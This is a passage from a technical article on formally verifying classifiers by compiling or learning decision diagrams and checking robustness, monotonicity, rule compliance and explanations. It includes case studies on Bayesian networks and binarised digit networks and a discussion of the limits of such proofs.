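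The experiments used three images from the 2019 study: a 0, an 8 and a smiling face, which the network classifies as a 0. The table gives the number of nodes in the learned diagram and the time in seconds. The last column gives the time taken to encode the region around the smiling face directly with a sequential program.

| Flips | Digit 0, learned | Digit 8, learned | Smile, learned | Smile, encoded directly |
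|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 node, 0.18 s | 1 node, 0.27 s | 1 node, 0.19 s | under 0.01 s |
| 2 | 1 node, 0.30 s | 1 node, 0.38 s | 258 nodes, 29 s | 0.01 s |
| 3 | 1 node, 0.48 s | 1 node, 0.63 s | 1,437 nodes, 430 s | 0.02 s |
| 4 | 1 node, 1.5 s | 1 node, 1.3 s | 6,048 nodes, 3,481 s | 0.04 s |
| 5 | 1 node, 1.7 s | 243 nodes, 121 s | 12,297 nodes, 25,645 s | 0.09 s |
| 6 | 509 nodes, 437 s | 765 nodes, 606 s | over 8 hours | 0.25 s |
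| 7 | 2,202 nodes, 2,210 s | 2,431 nodes, 3,231 s | over 8 hours | 0.52 s |

A diagram with one node means that the network gives the same answer throughout the region. Learning takes less than two seconds in these cases, because one or two equivalence queries are enough. The time rises steeply when the answer varies within the region. At five flips from the smiling face, learning took more than seven hours, about 285,000 times as long as the 0.09 seconds for direct encoding. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the smiling face is harder because it is far from a real 0.

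The learner is slow because each node may require another call to the SAT solver, and the formulas grow along with the diagram. Around the smiling face, the average time per node rose from 0.11 seconds at two flips to 2.1 seconds at five. The size of the final diagram does not explain why it is slow. At five flips the learned diagram has 12,297 nodes, and the directly encoded one, which covers the images classified as an 8, has 13,127.

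Larger regions also seem to make each call harder. Learning the 509-node diagram for images within six flips of the 0 took almost the same time as learning the 1,437-node diagram for images within three flips of the smiling face. There are 83 million images within six flips and only 43,745 within three.

Membership queries add to the running time. For 12,297 nodes, the upper limit is about 900 million queries, although a real run may need far fewer. The region of five flips contains only 8.3 million images, and running the network on all of them, at a modest 10,000 images per second, would take 14 minutes. This would count the images in each class, but it would not produce a diagram on which other questions are easy to answer.

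The direct method can also exploit this network's narrow hidden layer. Its five neurons have at most 32 combinations of outputs, and the 64 pixels affect the network's answer only through them. The learner cannot see the hidden layer and must infer its effect from the final answers. The test may therefore favour direct encoding more than a test on a network with a wide hidden layer would.

### Where learning still has an advantage

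Learning never builds a diagram with more nodes than the target diagram, because the nodes in each guess correspond to different nodes of the target. A compiler that joins the diagrams of neurons or blocks may produce very large intermediate diagrams even if the final one is tiny. Learning could therefore need less memory for a network with many neurons but simple behaviour in the chosen region. The SAT solver would still have to prove that the last guess agrees with the network, which can be slow if the network is large. Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods on only one small network, so it is unclear whether learning would be faster on any network of practical interest.

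Not every older learning method runs faster when the resulting diagram is smaller. *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023) describes a 2011 method by Chorowski and Zurada that also turns neural networks into ordered diagrams, but takes time of order n × 2^(2n) for n inputs. For 64 inputs, that is about 2 × 10^40 steps, however simple the network's decision function is.

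A second advantage is that the learner doesn't depend on how the model works, since it needs only a program that runs the model and a teacher that can check a guess. *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* criticises the 2019 method for changing the diagram several times and for using networks with restricted weights. Learning from counterexamples always involves repeated changes, but the restriction on weights comes from the translation into clauses, since the learner never reads a weight. With a different translation, the same learner could handle a network of step neurons with real weights, or a random forest.

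Nakamura tested the 2024 version of the algorithm on decision trees and random forests trained on 12 datasets. The trained model answered the membership queries. There was no exact equivalence check, so the learner stopped when its diagram agreed with the model on the training examples that the model had classified correctly. For decision trees, the diagrams were about as accurate as the original model on all but one dataset. For random forests, two of the 12 diagrams were too large to learn, and seven of the other ten were less accurate than the forest. Five of those ten had far fewer nodes than the forest. Such a diagram may be a useful smaller classifier, but a property proved on it need not hold for the original model.

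### Teachers that can miss a disagreement

For many systems, nobody knows how to answer an equivalence query exactly. In *Active Automata Learning with Advice*, Fica and Otop (2025) note that researchers have used automata learning to model smartcards and network protocols, answering membership queries by running the system. They also note that deciding whether a program is equivalent to an automaton is impossible in general. The equivalence check in these applications is only approximate.

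Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav faced a similar problem in 2018 when they used L* to extract automata from recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a list of real numbers as its memory. To check the learner's automaton, they divide the space of possible memories into finitely many regions, which gives a second, rougher automaton, and compare the two. When the automata disagree on a word, the network's answer shows which is wrong. If the learner's automaton is wrong, the word is a counterexample, and if the rougher one is wrong, they divide the space more finely. But when the automata agree, the network may still differ from both on some word. This problem does not arise for a binarised network with a fixed number of inputs, because a finite set of clauses can encode its whole behaviour.

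Random testing is another approximate check, but it can easily miss a rare disagreement. The guess in round 3 of the film example is wrong on one of the 16 instances, and ten random tests would have a 52% chance of missing it.

Mascherbauer and Aichernig (2026), in *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean*, prove what L\* guarantees with such a teacher. Lean is a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, and their proofs apply directly to the program that runs. A teacher is *sound* if it returns only genuine counterexamples, and *complete* if it accepts a guess only when the guess is correct. If the teacher is sound, learning ends and the automaton is no larger than the smallest correct one, but the automaton is certain to be correct only if the teacher is also complete. A teacher that tests random words is sound but not complete, so the learned automaton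 may be too small because it is missing some of the behaviour.

When the teacher is a SAT solver, soundness is easy to confirm by running the network on each counterexample, but completeness depends on the solver being correct when it finds no disagreement between the network and the diagram. Yang and colleagues point out that tools in the annual neural network verification competitions have repeatedly returned wrong results. Their proof-producing solver accepts both ordinary clauses and constraints that each encode a whole neuron, so it could check a diagram against a binarised network.

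Only the last of the n equivalence queries needs such a proof, since all the others end in counterexamples. With that proof, the verifier doesn't have to trust the learner either, because a diagram that agrees with the network on the whole region is correct however it was produced. A bug in the learner could waste time or leave superfluous nodes, which the usual reduction rules would remove. The Lean proof covers L* for automata and not Nakamura's algorithm, but a verified learner isn't necessary here. The proof for the last query still doesn't cover the translation into clauses.

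### Using what is already known

A verifier often knows something about the classifier in advance. Fica and Otop let the user supply this knowledge as rules about which words must get the same answer, so the learner can work out some answers without asking the teacher. They also consider one-sided rules, such as monotonicity, where if one word is accepted, another must be too. If the verifier knew that the film classifier was monotone in A, the negative answer for 1100 in round 2 would imply that 0100 is also negative, and the learner could skip that query in round 4. A mistaken rule can prevent the learner from ever finding the right diagram, but with an exact SAT check it could not lead the verifier to accept a wrong one.

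Insisting on one particular function is also wasteful when the diagram has to be correct only within a region. Any function that matches the network inside the region will do, and some of these functions may have smaller diagrams than others. But when a learner runs the network on an instance outside the region, it has to fit its diagram to the network's answer, even though the diagram's output there doesn't matter.

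Stan and colleagues study teachers that can answer "don't know" when acceptable solutions differ on a word. Their learner leaves the corresponding cells of its table open and uses a SAT solver to fill them in so that the table describes an automaton. If this is impossible, the solver identifies a small set of conflicting constraints, which the learner uses to find where it needs another state. They tested the method on separating two sets of words and on proving that systems with any number of components never reach a bad state. The method doesn't always return the smallest automaton. This matters little for proving safety, where any valid solution will do, but extra nodes in a compiled diagram would slow every later query.

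## Checking robustness, monotonicity and counts on the finished diagram

Once a diagram agrees with the classifier on every instance in the input region, it no longer matters whether a compiler or a learner built it. The verifier can check most of the properties defined earlier in one pass over the nodes, or by comparing pairs of nodes. Average robustness is harder to compute and can still be infeasible.

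The examples use the five-node film diagram with the variable order A, G, F, M. In each pair of children below, the child for value 0 comes first. Node n1 (A) leads to n2 or n3, n2 (G) leads to n4 or n3, n4 (F) leads to 0 or n5, and n3 (F) and n5 (M) each lead to 0 or 1.

### Finding the nearest instance with the other answer

To compute the robustness of a negative instance, the verifier works out how many flips it takes to get from each node to endpoint 1. The number is 0 at endpoint 1 itself and infinite at endpoint 0. At a test node, following the edge for the instance's own value is free, and following the other edge costs one flip:

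$$r(\text{node}) = \min\{\, r(\text{own child}),\; 1 + r(\text{other child}) \,\}.$$

For a positive instance, the two endpoints swap values. Shi and colleagues state this recurrence and credit the method to *Formal Verification of Bayesian Network Classifiers*. Working from the bottom up gives these values for the film 0000.

| Node | Cost by its own edge | Cost by the other edge | Flips needed |
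|---|---|---|---|
| n5 (M) | infinite | 1 + 0 | 1 |
| n4 (F) | infinite | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| n3 (F) | infinite | 1 + 0 | 1 |
| n2 (G) | 2 | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| n1 (A) | 2 | 1 + 1 | 2 |

The film therefore has robustness 2. The procedure visits each node once, so its running time is linear in the size of the diagram. Features that a path skips keep their original values, so they don't add to the number of changes.

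Following the edge with the smallest distance at each node, starting from the root, gives the nearest positive films. The two edges tie at n1 and n2, so there are three such films, 1010, 0110 and 0011. The user can run the original classifier on the original instance and on any of these three. If the classifier disagrees with the diagram on either input, the compiler has a bug.

The verifier can also give some flips a different weight. A lender who wants to know what an applicant could do to get a loan can give changes to the applicant's age an infinite weight. If changing the cast has infinite weight, the robustness of the film 0000 becomes infinite, because no change to the other three features makes its classification positive.

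### Rules, irrelevant features and counts

To check an if-then rule that fixes some features, the program replaces every node that tests a fixed feature with its child for the fixed value. For the rule "if F = 1, the answer is 1", n3 becomes endpoint 1 and n4 becomes n5. Only one path to endpoint 0 remains, with A, G and M all off, so the counterexample is 0010.

Counting the positive instances on the same diagram shows how often the rule holds. Their share is 1/2 at n5, 3/4 at n2 and 7/8 at the root, so the rule fails for one of the eight films with a famous cast. If the features are independent but not equally likely to be on or off, the program uses weighted averages. With A, G and M each present in 90% of these films, the shares are 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, which gives the failure probability of 0.001 mentioned earlier.

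Shih and colleagues instead impose a condition by redirecting every edge that contradicts it to endpoint 0. This gives the wrong count if some paths skip the conditioned feature. For the condition M = 1, the only edge to redirect is the one from n5 for M = 0, which already leads to 0. The diagram and its count of 7 therefore stay the same, although only 4 positive films have marketing. Replacing the nodes avoids this error because the program then counts over only the remaining features.

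Checking a rule that counts features takes one more step. To check "if at least three of the four features are present, the answer is 1", the program swaps the 0 and 1 endpoints of the film diagram and joins it by AND with a diagram for "at least three of four". The joined diagram accepts only 1101, which is therefore the rule's only counterexample. Joining diagrams with s and t nodes takes time at most proportional to s × t.

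A feature is irrelevant exactly when no node in the reduced OBDD tests it, so checking irrelevance requires no search. If a node tests the feature, its two children compute different functions, since otherwise reduction would have deleted the node. The children therefore give different answers for some setting of the later features, so there are two instances that differ only in this feature and get different answers. All four film features appear in the diagram, so none is irrelevant. Fixing A = 1 leaves only n3, so G and M are irrelevant for films with an adapted screenplay.

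Counting also gives the *marginal* of each feature, which is the share of instances with a given answer in which that feature is on. Two passes give the marginals of all features. The first computes the share of positive instances below each node, as before, and the second works down from the root to compute the share of all instances that reach each node. The marginal of marketing (M) among positive films, for example, is 4/7. An eighth of all films reach n5, and half of these have marketing and are positive, which is 1/16 of all films. Another 3/8 of all films are positive without the diagram testing M, so half of those, 3/16 of all films, have marketing. The total is 1/4 of all films, which is 4/7 of the 7/16 that are positive. The marginal is also 4/7 for A and G, and 1 for F.

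### Monotonicity and comparing two classifiers

A classifier is monotone in X exactly when, at every node that tests X, any setting of the later features that gives 1 from the 0-child also gives 1 from the 1-child.

To test whether one node implies another, the program walks down from both at once. If both nodes test the same feature, it moves down from both. Otherwise, it moves down only from the node whose feature comes earlier in the diagram's order. The implication fails if the same feature values lead from the first node to 1 and from the second to 0.

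At the root of the film diagram, the program checks whether n2 implies n3. Node n2 tests G, which comes before F, so the program checks the pairs (n4, n3) and (n3, n3). The second pair holds trivially. In the first, both nodes test F, which leads to the pairs (0, 0) and (n5, 1). Both hold, because 0 implies every function and every function implies 1. At n2, the program needs the pair (n4, n3) again and looks up the result. The other three nodes pass because their 0-child is the endpoint 0. The classifier is therefore monotone in all four features.

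A diagram with s nodes has at most s² pairs of nodes. If the program stores the result for each pair, it can check all features together in time quadratic in s, the bound Shih and colleagues cite.

A failed check gives the user two instances that differ in one feature. Suppose marketing counted against films with neither an adapted screenplay nor great cinematography, so that n5 led to 1 for M = 0 and to 0 for M = 1. The check would then fail at n5. Combining the values on the path from the root to n5 with each value of M gives the instances 0010, which is positive, and 0011, which is negative. Because n5 is the only node that tests M and the reverse implication holds there, this altered classifier would be anti-monotone in M and therefore still unate.

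The same walk can compare two classifiers whose diagrams use the same feature order, which is what Chan and Darwiche originally set out to do. The program starts at both roots, and the classifiers disagree wherever the walk ends at different endpoints. The film classifier and a simpler one that tests only F disagree on one of the 16 instances, 0010. A developer could use this to find which applicants would get a different decision from a retrained model.

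Most of these procedures also work on SDDs. To compute robustness, the program gives each input of the circuit the value 0 if it matches the instance and 1 if it doesn't. An AND gate adds the values of its inputs, which share no features, and an OR gate takes the smallest value. If the instance is positive, the program negates the SDD first. The table gives the running times, where s is the size of the diagram or circuit.

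| Query | OBDD | SDD |
|---|---|---|
| Instance robustness | one pass, O(s) | one pass, O(s) |
| Rule that fixes features | one pass, O(s) | one pass, O(s) |
| Irrelevant features | read off the tested features, O(s) | O(s) |
| Count, or marginals of all features | one or two passes, O(s) | one or two passes, O(s) |
| Monotonicity | compare pairs of nodes, O(s²) for all features | one join per feature, O(s²) each |
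| Comparison of two classifiers of sizes s and t | compare pairs of nodes, O(st) | joins of the two circuits, O(st) each |
| Model robustness | repeated joins, exponential in the worst case | the same |

### Averaging robustness over all instances

Running the one-pass procedure on each of 2^256 images is impossible, so Shi and colleagues compute model robustness on whole sets of instances. Let h₁ be the classifier f, which represents all positive instances. The next function, h₂, represents those that stay positive after any single flip. In general,

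$$h_k = \bigwedge_X \left( h_{k-1}[X{=}0] \;\wedge\; h_{k-1}[X{=}1] \right),$$

where the large symbol means AND over all features. An instance belongs to h_k if it belongs to h_{k−1} and still does so after any one feature is flipped. By induction, h_k therefore represents exactly the positive instances with robustness at least k.

The program repeats this step until no instances remain. The last k for which h_k is not empty is the maximum robustness among positive instances, and that h_k contains the most robust instances. The instances in h_k but not in h_{k+1} have robustness exactly k, so counting them for each k gives the full distribution. To find only the average, the program can add up the counts of h₁, h₂ and so on, since an instance with robustness k appears in the first k sets.

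Seven films are positive. Setting F to 0 makes the film function 0 everywhere, so h₂ is empty and all seven have robustness 1. For the negative films, the program starts from the negated diagram, which has nine instances. Only 0000 stays negative whichever single variable is flipped, so the next set has one instance and the set after that is empty. The total is 7 + 9 + 1 = 17, which divided by 16 gives a model robustness of 17/16.

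Shi and colleagues warn that the method may take exponential time. Each round makes up to two joins per feature, and the result of one join is an input to the next. Each join takes polynomial time in the sizes of its inputs, but those inputs can grow. Even if f has a small diagram, the set of instances at least five flips from the other class may need a much larger one. If the method takes too long, a verifier can still estimate the average by running the one-pass procedure on a random sample of instances, though this gives only a statistical guarantee and may miss the most robust instances.

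### Which features settle an answer

Shih and colleagues define a *prime-implicant explanation* as a set of an instance's feature values that guarantees the answer whatever values the other features take, and from which no value can be dropped without losing the guarantee. All the other features can therefore change at once, whereas robustness concerns changes to any small number of features.

The film 1110 has two such explanations, A = F = 1 and G = F = 1. For 0000, the explanations are F = 0 on its own and A = G = M = 0, so explanations of the same answer can have different lengths.

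Each explanation is an if-then rule that holds for every instance, so the procedure for rules can verify it in one pass. A program can find an explanation by starting with all the values of the instance and dropping them one at a time, restoring a value if the remaining values no longer determine the answer. This takes one pass per feature but may not find the shortest explanation.

Finding all explanations takes more work, and Shih and colleagues use a recursive algorithm to do it. At a node that tests X, the algorithm first finds the explanations that don't mention X. These must guarantee the same answer for both values of X, so it joins the two children by AND and finds the explanations of the result. It then finds the explanations of each child separately, adds the corresponding value of X and drops those it has already covered. At the root of the film diagram, joining n2 and n3 gives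 F AND (G OR M), whose explanations are G = F = 1 and M = F = 1. The child for A = 1 adds A = F = 1, and the child for A = 0 adds nothing new.

A classifier can have exponentially many explanations, but usually far fewer apply to any one instance. Shih and colleagues therefore follow only the branches that match the instance. On a classifier of congressional votes, this reduced the average size of the diagram that stores the explanations from 2,144 to 139 and halved the running time to 0.02 seconds.

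Explanations also determine robustness. Changing an answer requires flipping at least one feature in every explanation, because any unchanged explanation still guarantees the answer. If a set of features overlaps with every explanation, flipping some or all of the features in that set changes the answer. The robustness of an instance is therefore the size of the smallest such set. The two explanations of 0000 have no feature in common, so changing its answer takes at least two flips. All three explanations of 1111 include F, so flipping F is enough.

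### Bayesian networks: votes, students and printers

The congressional classifier is a naive Bayes model that predicts whether a member of the US House of Representatives is a Republican from 16 yes/no votes. It is 91.0% accurate, and its diagram has 630 nodes. It classifies 32,256 of the 65,536 possible voting records as Republican.

Shih and colleagues examined one Republican whom the model classified correctly. That classification has 30 explanations, and the two shortest contain nine votes each. One of them consists of yes votes on crime, freezing physicians' fees, aid to El Salvador and the right to sue under the Superfund law, and no votes on the budget resolution, a ban on anti-satellite tests, aid to the Nicaraguan Contras, the MX missile and duty-free exports. The other seven votes could all have been different without changing the classification. Over all voting records, the classifier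 has 506 explanations, of which 308 contain ten votes. The explanations range from 9 to 13 votes, so eight votes are never enough to determine how the model classifies a member.

The paper also computes which of the member's seven yes votes the answer needs if all the no votes stay as they are. Three are enough, for example those on physicians' fees, El Salvador and crime, and finding them takes linear time. For monotone classifiers, this second kind of explanation matches the shortest prime-implicant explanations. Here it is much shorter than they are, because it assumes the no votes don't change.

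This classifier fails the monotonicity check because a yes vote on some issues is evidence that a member is a Democrat, which is not a defect. A naive Bayes classifier with 0/1 features is unate in every feature, so recording those votes with 1 for no and 0 for yes would make it monotone. A verifier should therefore decide which direction each feature ought to push the answer before treating a failed check as a fault.

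*Formal Verification of Bayesian Network Classifiers* studies educational assessment, among other domains. Monotonicity is a natural property to check there, because getting one more thing right shouldn't make a student fail.

Monotonicity restricts the direction in which a feature can change the answer, but not how close a student is to the decision boundary. A monotone classifier could pass a student who would fail if a single feature were turned off. An assessor would therefore want to compute robustness as well, and review any such student before relying on the decision.

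Researchers have used win95pts, a printer diagnosis network that links a computer's configuration and hardware to the printing problems a user observes, mainly to test how practical the checks are. Stepka and colleagues ran ten random if-then rules and ten random monotonicity queries on it with their SAT-based method. Each query took a few seconds, so a developer could run a long list of checks in one session. But because the queries were random, the results can't be used to judge whether the network gives good advice about printers. Nicoletti and colleagues use the same network as a case study for probability queries in BayesL.

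### What a failed check gives the user

The counterexamples are often more useful than the verdict. In their credit-scoring test, Stepka and colleagues examined the network that satisfied seven of the 11 expert rules. One of the rules it broke requires a positive decision for applicants who meet eight conditions, including some on age, debt and assets. The tool returned two groups of applicants who meet all eight but get a negative decision, and marked the features that make no difference within each group. An expert can then judge whether the network or the rule is wrong.

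They also checked all ten networks for monotonicity. They fixed five features to describe an applicant with no debt, a high net worth, steady work in a moderately paid profession and a very good payment record. They then tested whether the decision could switch between positive and negative more than once as the applicant's assets rose. Seven networks passed and three failed, including the one that satisfied the most expert rules. All five networks that broke every rule passed. A model can therefore do well on one property and badly on another, so a verifier has to check each property that matters.

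The three failures need a closer look because of the flaw in the published pseudocode described earlier. The check leaves five other features free, including age and income, so the applicants it compares may differ in these too. If the three applicants in a counterexample differ only in their assets, the violation is real. If they also differ in income, the user has to repeat the check with income held equal. The seven passes are reliable because the flawed check is stricter than it needs to be.

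A violation can also explain errors that testing has already found. Van der Gaag and colleagues checked a network for staging oesophageal cancer. Its accuracy was about 85% on the records of 156 patients, but it gave the wrong stage for one identifiable group. They ran their approximate monotonicity algorithm, which needs no diagram, on a simplified version of the network with two values per variable. It proved monotonicity for 19 of the 21 observable variables and left two undecided. Closer examination showed that both violated the property, which explained why the network failed for that group of patients.

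### Networks that read handwritten digits

Shi and colleagues ran the same kinds of query on the SDDs of their small convolutional networks, which they had trained on the USPS dataset of handwritten digits. One of these networks distinguishes 0 from 1 with 98.74% accuracy on test images.

The shortest prime-implicant explanation for a correctly classified 0 from the test set consists of three white pixels. Handwriting is white on black in these images. If those three pixels are white, the network classifies the image as 0 whatever the other 253 pixels show. This covers 2^253 images, one eighth of all possible images. For a 1, the shortest explanation consisted of two white pixels in the centre and three black patches to the left and right.

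The explanations made it easy to construct images that the network misclassifies. The group kept the three white pixels and filled in the rest so that the image looked like a 1 to a person, and the network still classified it as a 0. They also made images that looked like a 1 to the network but a 0 to a person. They didn't have to search for these images, because the proof guarantees the network's output however the remaining pixels are filled in. Testing had not revealed the problem. The group concludes that the network had learned which pixels best separate the two digits in the training set, rather than what makes a 0 or a 1.

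Two further queries describe the network as a whole. The marginals show that when the answer is "1", pixels in the middle of the image are somewhat more likely to be white, as one would expect. But marginals are averages over all images and do not show what any one pixel does. The group therefore also tested each pixel for unateness and found that most can change the answer in only one direction, which suggests that the network's behaviour is fairly simple.

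This second query also found a block of pixels near the middle of the image that never affect the answer. Unlike the unused pixels at the right and bottom edges, they feed into the network, but they reach the output neuron through only one of its nine inputs, and its decision never depends on that input. An input can have a nonzero weight and still have no influence, like the feature W in the earlier example of a neuron with weights 2, 2, 2 and 1.

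The robustness study compares the two networks that tell 1 from 2 and differ only in their random seed.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Model robustness (average over all images) | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Maximum robustness | 27 | 13 |
| Average robustness of test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |

The two networks differ in accuracy by only 1.25 percentage points, but over all possible images, changing the first network's answer takes on average more than three times as many flips as changing the second's. This average may not be the right measure, because most possible images look like noise. On the test images, the first network is still more robust, but only by a factor of 1.7. Both networks are also much less robust on real digits than on the average image, so model robustness alone would make them look more robust on handwriting than they are.

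The first network has a maximum robustness of 27, so the program needs 27 rounds before no images remain. Each round takes two joins for each pixel that can affect the answer, and there are up to 169 such pixels, so computing these figures takes up to about 9,000 joins for one class. The intermediate SDDs evidently stayed small enough here, but both networks have small SDDs to begin with.

For the second network, Shi and colleagues also found the most and least robust test images. Among the least robust are a 1 and a 2 for which flipping one pixel changes the classification, and the query returns the altered image along with the original. They suggest running this query on the training set too, because examples with very low robustness may be anomalous or point to a weakness in the classifier. Examples with very high robustness show what the classifier treats as a typical 1 or 2.

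## Judging what a proof covers and what stays out of reach

A finished diagram gives exact answers about one decision function on 0/1 inputs. People who rely on those answers usually care about something slightly different, such as a program running on a phone, the images its camera produces, or whether it recognises digits sensibly. A correct proof can mislead them if these differ from what the verifier analysed.

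### When the deployed model is not the verified one

Shi and colleagues trained their networks with sigmoid activations, which output numbers between 0 and 1, and replaced them with step functions before compiling. This can change a network's answers. Suppose two hidden neurons each have a total of 0.4, and the output neuron fires when their outputs add up to at least 1.5. With step functions, both hidden neurons output 1 and the output neuron fires. With sigmoids, each outputs about 0.6, so the sum is only about 1.2 and the output neuron doesn't fire. Running both networks on the same test images shows how often their answers differ, but a proof about the step network is only safe to use if the developer deploys that network.

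Truncating a neuron's weights causes the same problem. If the original neuron has to stay in use, two diagrams can bound its output. Dropping all digits after the second decimal place changes each weight by less than 0.01, so with 256 inputs it changes the total by less than 2.56. The verifier compiles the truncated neuron twice, first with its threshold raised by 2.56 and then with it lowered by 2.56. The original neuron gives 1 whenever the first diagram does, and 0 whenever the second does. The number of images left undecided is the number on which the two diagrams differ.

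Preprocessing also affects what a proof covers, because the compilers work on black and white pixels but a camera records shades of grey. If the program turns every pixel above 0.5 white, a pixel at 0.49 flips after a much smaller change than a pixel at 0. Slightly brighter lighting can therefore flip many pixels at once, and a proof that covers four flips may not cover it. To get a guarantee in grey levels, the verifier can find the pixels close enough to 0.5 for the allowed change to flip them, let those be either black or white, and fix the rest. If there are 12 such pixels, only 4,096 black-and-white images need checking.

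Jia and Rinard avoid this problem by making the preprocessing part of the model. Their networks round each grey level to a multiple of a fixed step, and the solver considers every rounded value that an allowed change can produce. They tried several step sizes and saw no noticeable effect on test accuracy.

Weights can also change after verification, through radiation or a deliberate attack on the memory that stores them. Wurm proves that allowing for uncertain weights makes verification much harder, even for networks whose neurons only add up their weighted inputs. Unknown weights multiply unknown activations, so the verifier has to solve polynomial equations instead of linear ones. For a binarised network with 20,000 weights, a verifier could check the reversal of each weight separately, but there are about 200 million pairs of weights that could reverse together.

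### Rounding errors

Computers usually store real numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of significant digits, and round after each operation. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which comes to 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Changing the order of the operations can also change the result. Most verifiers of real-valued networks treat the arithmetic as exact.

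Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point rounding error can invalidate a proof. They took 32 handwritten digits and 32 small colour photographs, and adjusted the brightness of each image until an exact verifier only just declared the network robust there. They then searched the region declared safe for an image that the running network classified differently. They tried five standard implementations of the same network for each image, and found a misclassified image in 82 of the 320 cases. They warn that proving robustness to a slightly larger change than necessary does not guarantee protection against rounding error, because some networks have much larger errors than others.

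For networks trained in the ordinary way, the danger seems to be confined to borderline inputs. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studied a certifier that computes an upper bound on how fast a network's outputs can change as its input changes. It certifies an image if this bound shows that no input change of the allowed size could erase the winning class's lead. Murray found false certificates on all three networks tested, but only for changes of about 0.000002 or less. A search at the usual sizes, between 0.141 and 0.3, found none.

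An attacker who controls the weights can make the errors much larger. Murray added a million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelled the effect in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but in floating-point arithmetic, rounding the large numbers loses the small differences between classes. The digit network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, yet at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates were now false. On the photographs, at least 370 certificates (7.9%) were false. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the precision or order of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly, and these networks misled every verifier the team tested. Someone who verifies a network from an untrusted source therefore has more reason to worry about rounding than someone who trained the network themselves.

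Murray's remedy is to calculate how far rounding could move the outputs and require a correspondingly larger lead. The drawback was small on four of the five tasks tested, but larger on the colour photographs.

Binarised networks avoid most rounding errors because their neurons add whole numbers, which a computer can do exactly. The rescaling that follows may still use floating-point arithmetic, which could put a borderline total on the wrong side of zero. But a neuron with 100 inputs has only 101 possible totals, so the developer can run the deployed code on all of them and check that the neuron switches at the same total as in the verified model. For a Bayesian network classifier, the developer can deploy the compiled diagram itself, which computes exactly the function that the verifier analysed but no longer reports a probability.

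### Errors in the tools

A mistake in the compiler can produce a diagram of the wrong function. Checkable proofs don't cover the translation of the model into a formula, and this step may be hard to check because the model's file format is vague. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, point out that ONNX, the standard format for exchanging networks, has no formal definition. Its documentation describes the convolution operator in a single sentence. A method that has been proved correct may still be implemented in unverified code. Murray checked the theory behind the new certifier in the proof assistant Rocq, but ran the experiments with a separate, unverified Python program.

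A simple test can reveal many compiler errors. For every node of a reduced diagram, there are two instances that differ only in the feature tested at that node and get different answers. Running the deployed model on both instances for each node exercises the whole diagram and takes two evaluations per node. A single disagreement between the model and the diagram proves that something is wrong, but agreement on these instances doesn't prove that the two agree everywhere.

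### Which inputs the numbers describe

The more robust of Shi and colleagues' two networks for telling the digits 1 and 2 apart has a model robustness of 11.77. This is an average over all 2^256 possible images, nearly all of which are noise, with between 100 and 156 white pixels scattered at random. On test images the average was only 4.47.

Weighting the instances by how likely they are would give a more useful average. If P is a probability distribution over the instances, then

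$$\sum_{\mathbf{x}} P(\mathbf{x})\, r_f(\mathbf{x}) \;=\; \sum_{k \geq 1} P\big(r_f(\mathbf{x}) \geq k\big).$$

The sets of instances with robustness at least k are the same as before, so the slow joins don't have to be repeated and only the final counts change. For the film classifier, the unweighted average is 1.06. If each of the four features is present independently in 10% of films, 0000 has a probability of 0.656 and the average rises to 1.66. A Bayesian network classifier comes with its own distribution, but an average based on it is only as reliable as the network's probabilities. Under the film network's distribution, 0000 has a probability of 0.053 and the average is 1.05.

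The pixels of a real image are far from independent, which makes exact weighting computationally demanding. Suppose the diagram orders the pixels of a 16 by 16 image row by row, and the probability that a pixel is white depends on its neighbours to the left and above. Computing the next probability then requires the values of the last 16 pixels, so the program may have to store 2^16 = 65,536 shares per node instead of one. Even this model would be too simple to generate convincing digits.

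Averaging over a sample of real images takes much less computation, since each image needs one pass over the diagram, but the result is a statistical estimate. If 1,000 randomly chosen images all pass a check, the share of images that fail could be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence). The estimate applies only as long as new images come from the same source.

Cordeiro and colleagues explain that in most cases nobody has a precise definition of the inputs a network will receive in use. The usual substitute is a small region around each training example. A diagram built for such a region gives no guarantee outside it, so a program that uses the diagram should first check that each new input lies inside the region. A developer can also measure how many held-out test images fall within any verified region, because if few do, the proofs cover little of what the classifier will receive in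 use.

### Changes that people care about

The number of flipped pixels is a poor measure of how different two images look. Moving a stroke that is two pixels wide and 12 pixels tall one pixel to the side flips 24 pixels, but a reader sees the same digit. More than 10^33 images lie within 24 flips of any 16 by 16 image, and most of them look like the original covered in specks. Robustness to all 24-pixel changes is therefore far more than the user wants. The less robust of the two networks doesn't have it on any image, since its maximum robustness is 13.

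For a single image, shifts and rotations can be checked directly, without a diagram. Suppose a program rotates an image by copying each new pixel from the nearest pixel of the original. The source of each pixel changes at only finitely many angles, so rotations of up to 15 degrees produce a finite list of images. If the classifier gives the same answer on all of them, that proves no rotation in this range changes its answer.

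A new style of handwriting has no such rule. The developer can collect examples and test them, but can't list every image a person would accept as a 7.

### Properties that are not about the decision function

A classifier is *calibrated* if, among the cases to which it gives a probability of 90%, about 90% turn out positive. In the pregnancy example, a wide range of priors gives the same eight answers. These priors imply very different probabilities for an individual woman, but no query on the diagram can distinguish between them. Finding out which is right requires data on actual pregnancies. Measuring accuracy also requires data, because accuracy depends on the correct labels as well as on the function.

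A proof also can't establish causal claims. A diagram can prove that a lender's classifier would approve an applicant if the record showed a savings account, but not that opening an account would make the applicant more likely to repay, or that the rest of the record would stay the same. This matters for fairness because a classifier whose decision function doesn't depend on a protected feature could still treat two groups differently by relying on a postcode closely associated with that feature.

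### Properties without a suitable formal statement

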